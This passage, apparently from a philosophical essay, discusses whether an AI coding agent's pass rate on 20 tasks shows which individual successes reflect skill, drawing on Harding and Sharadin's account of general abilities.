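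The pass rates also don't show which of the 18 successes deserve credit. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the general ability to hit a home run from the ability to hit one on the next pitch, and their account is about general abilities. Credit for a particular success is a separate question from both. Fielding's hit was skilful although he would have failed at nearly every other target, and an agent that passes only 5 tasks in 20 may have passed any one of them through skill. To judge a particular patch, the developers would have to look at how it works and why it passed.
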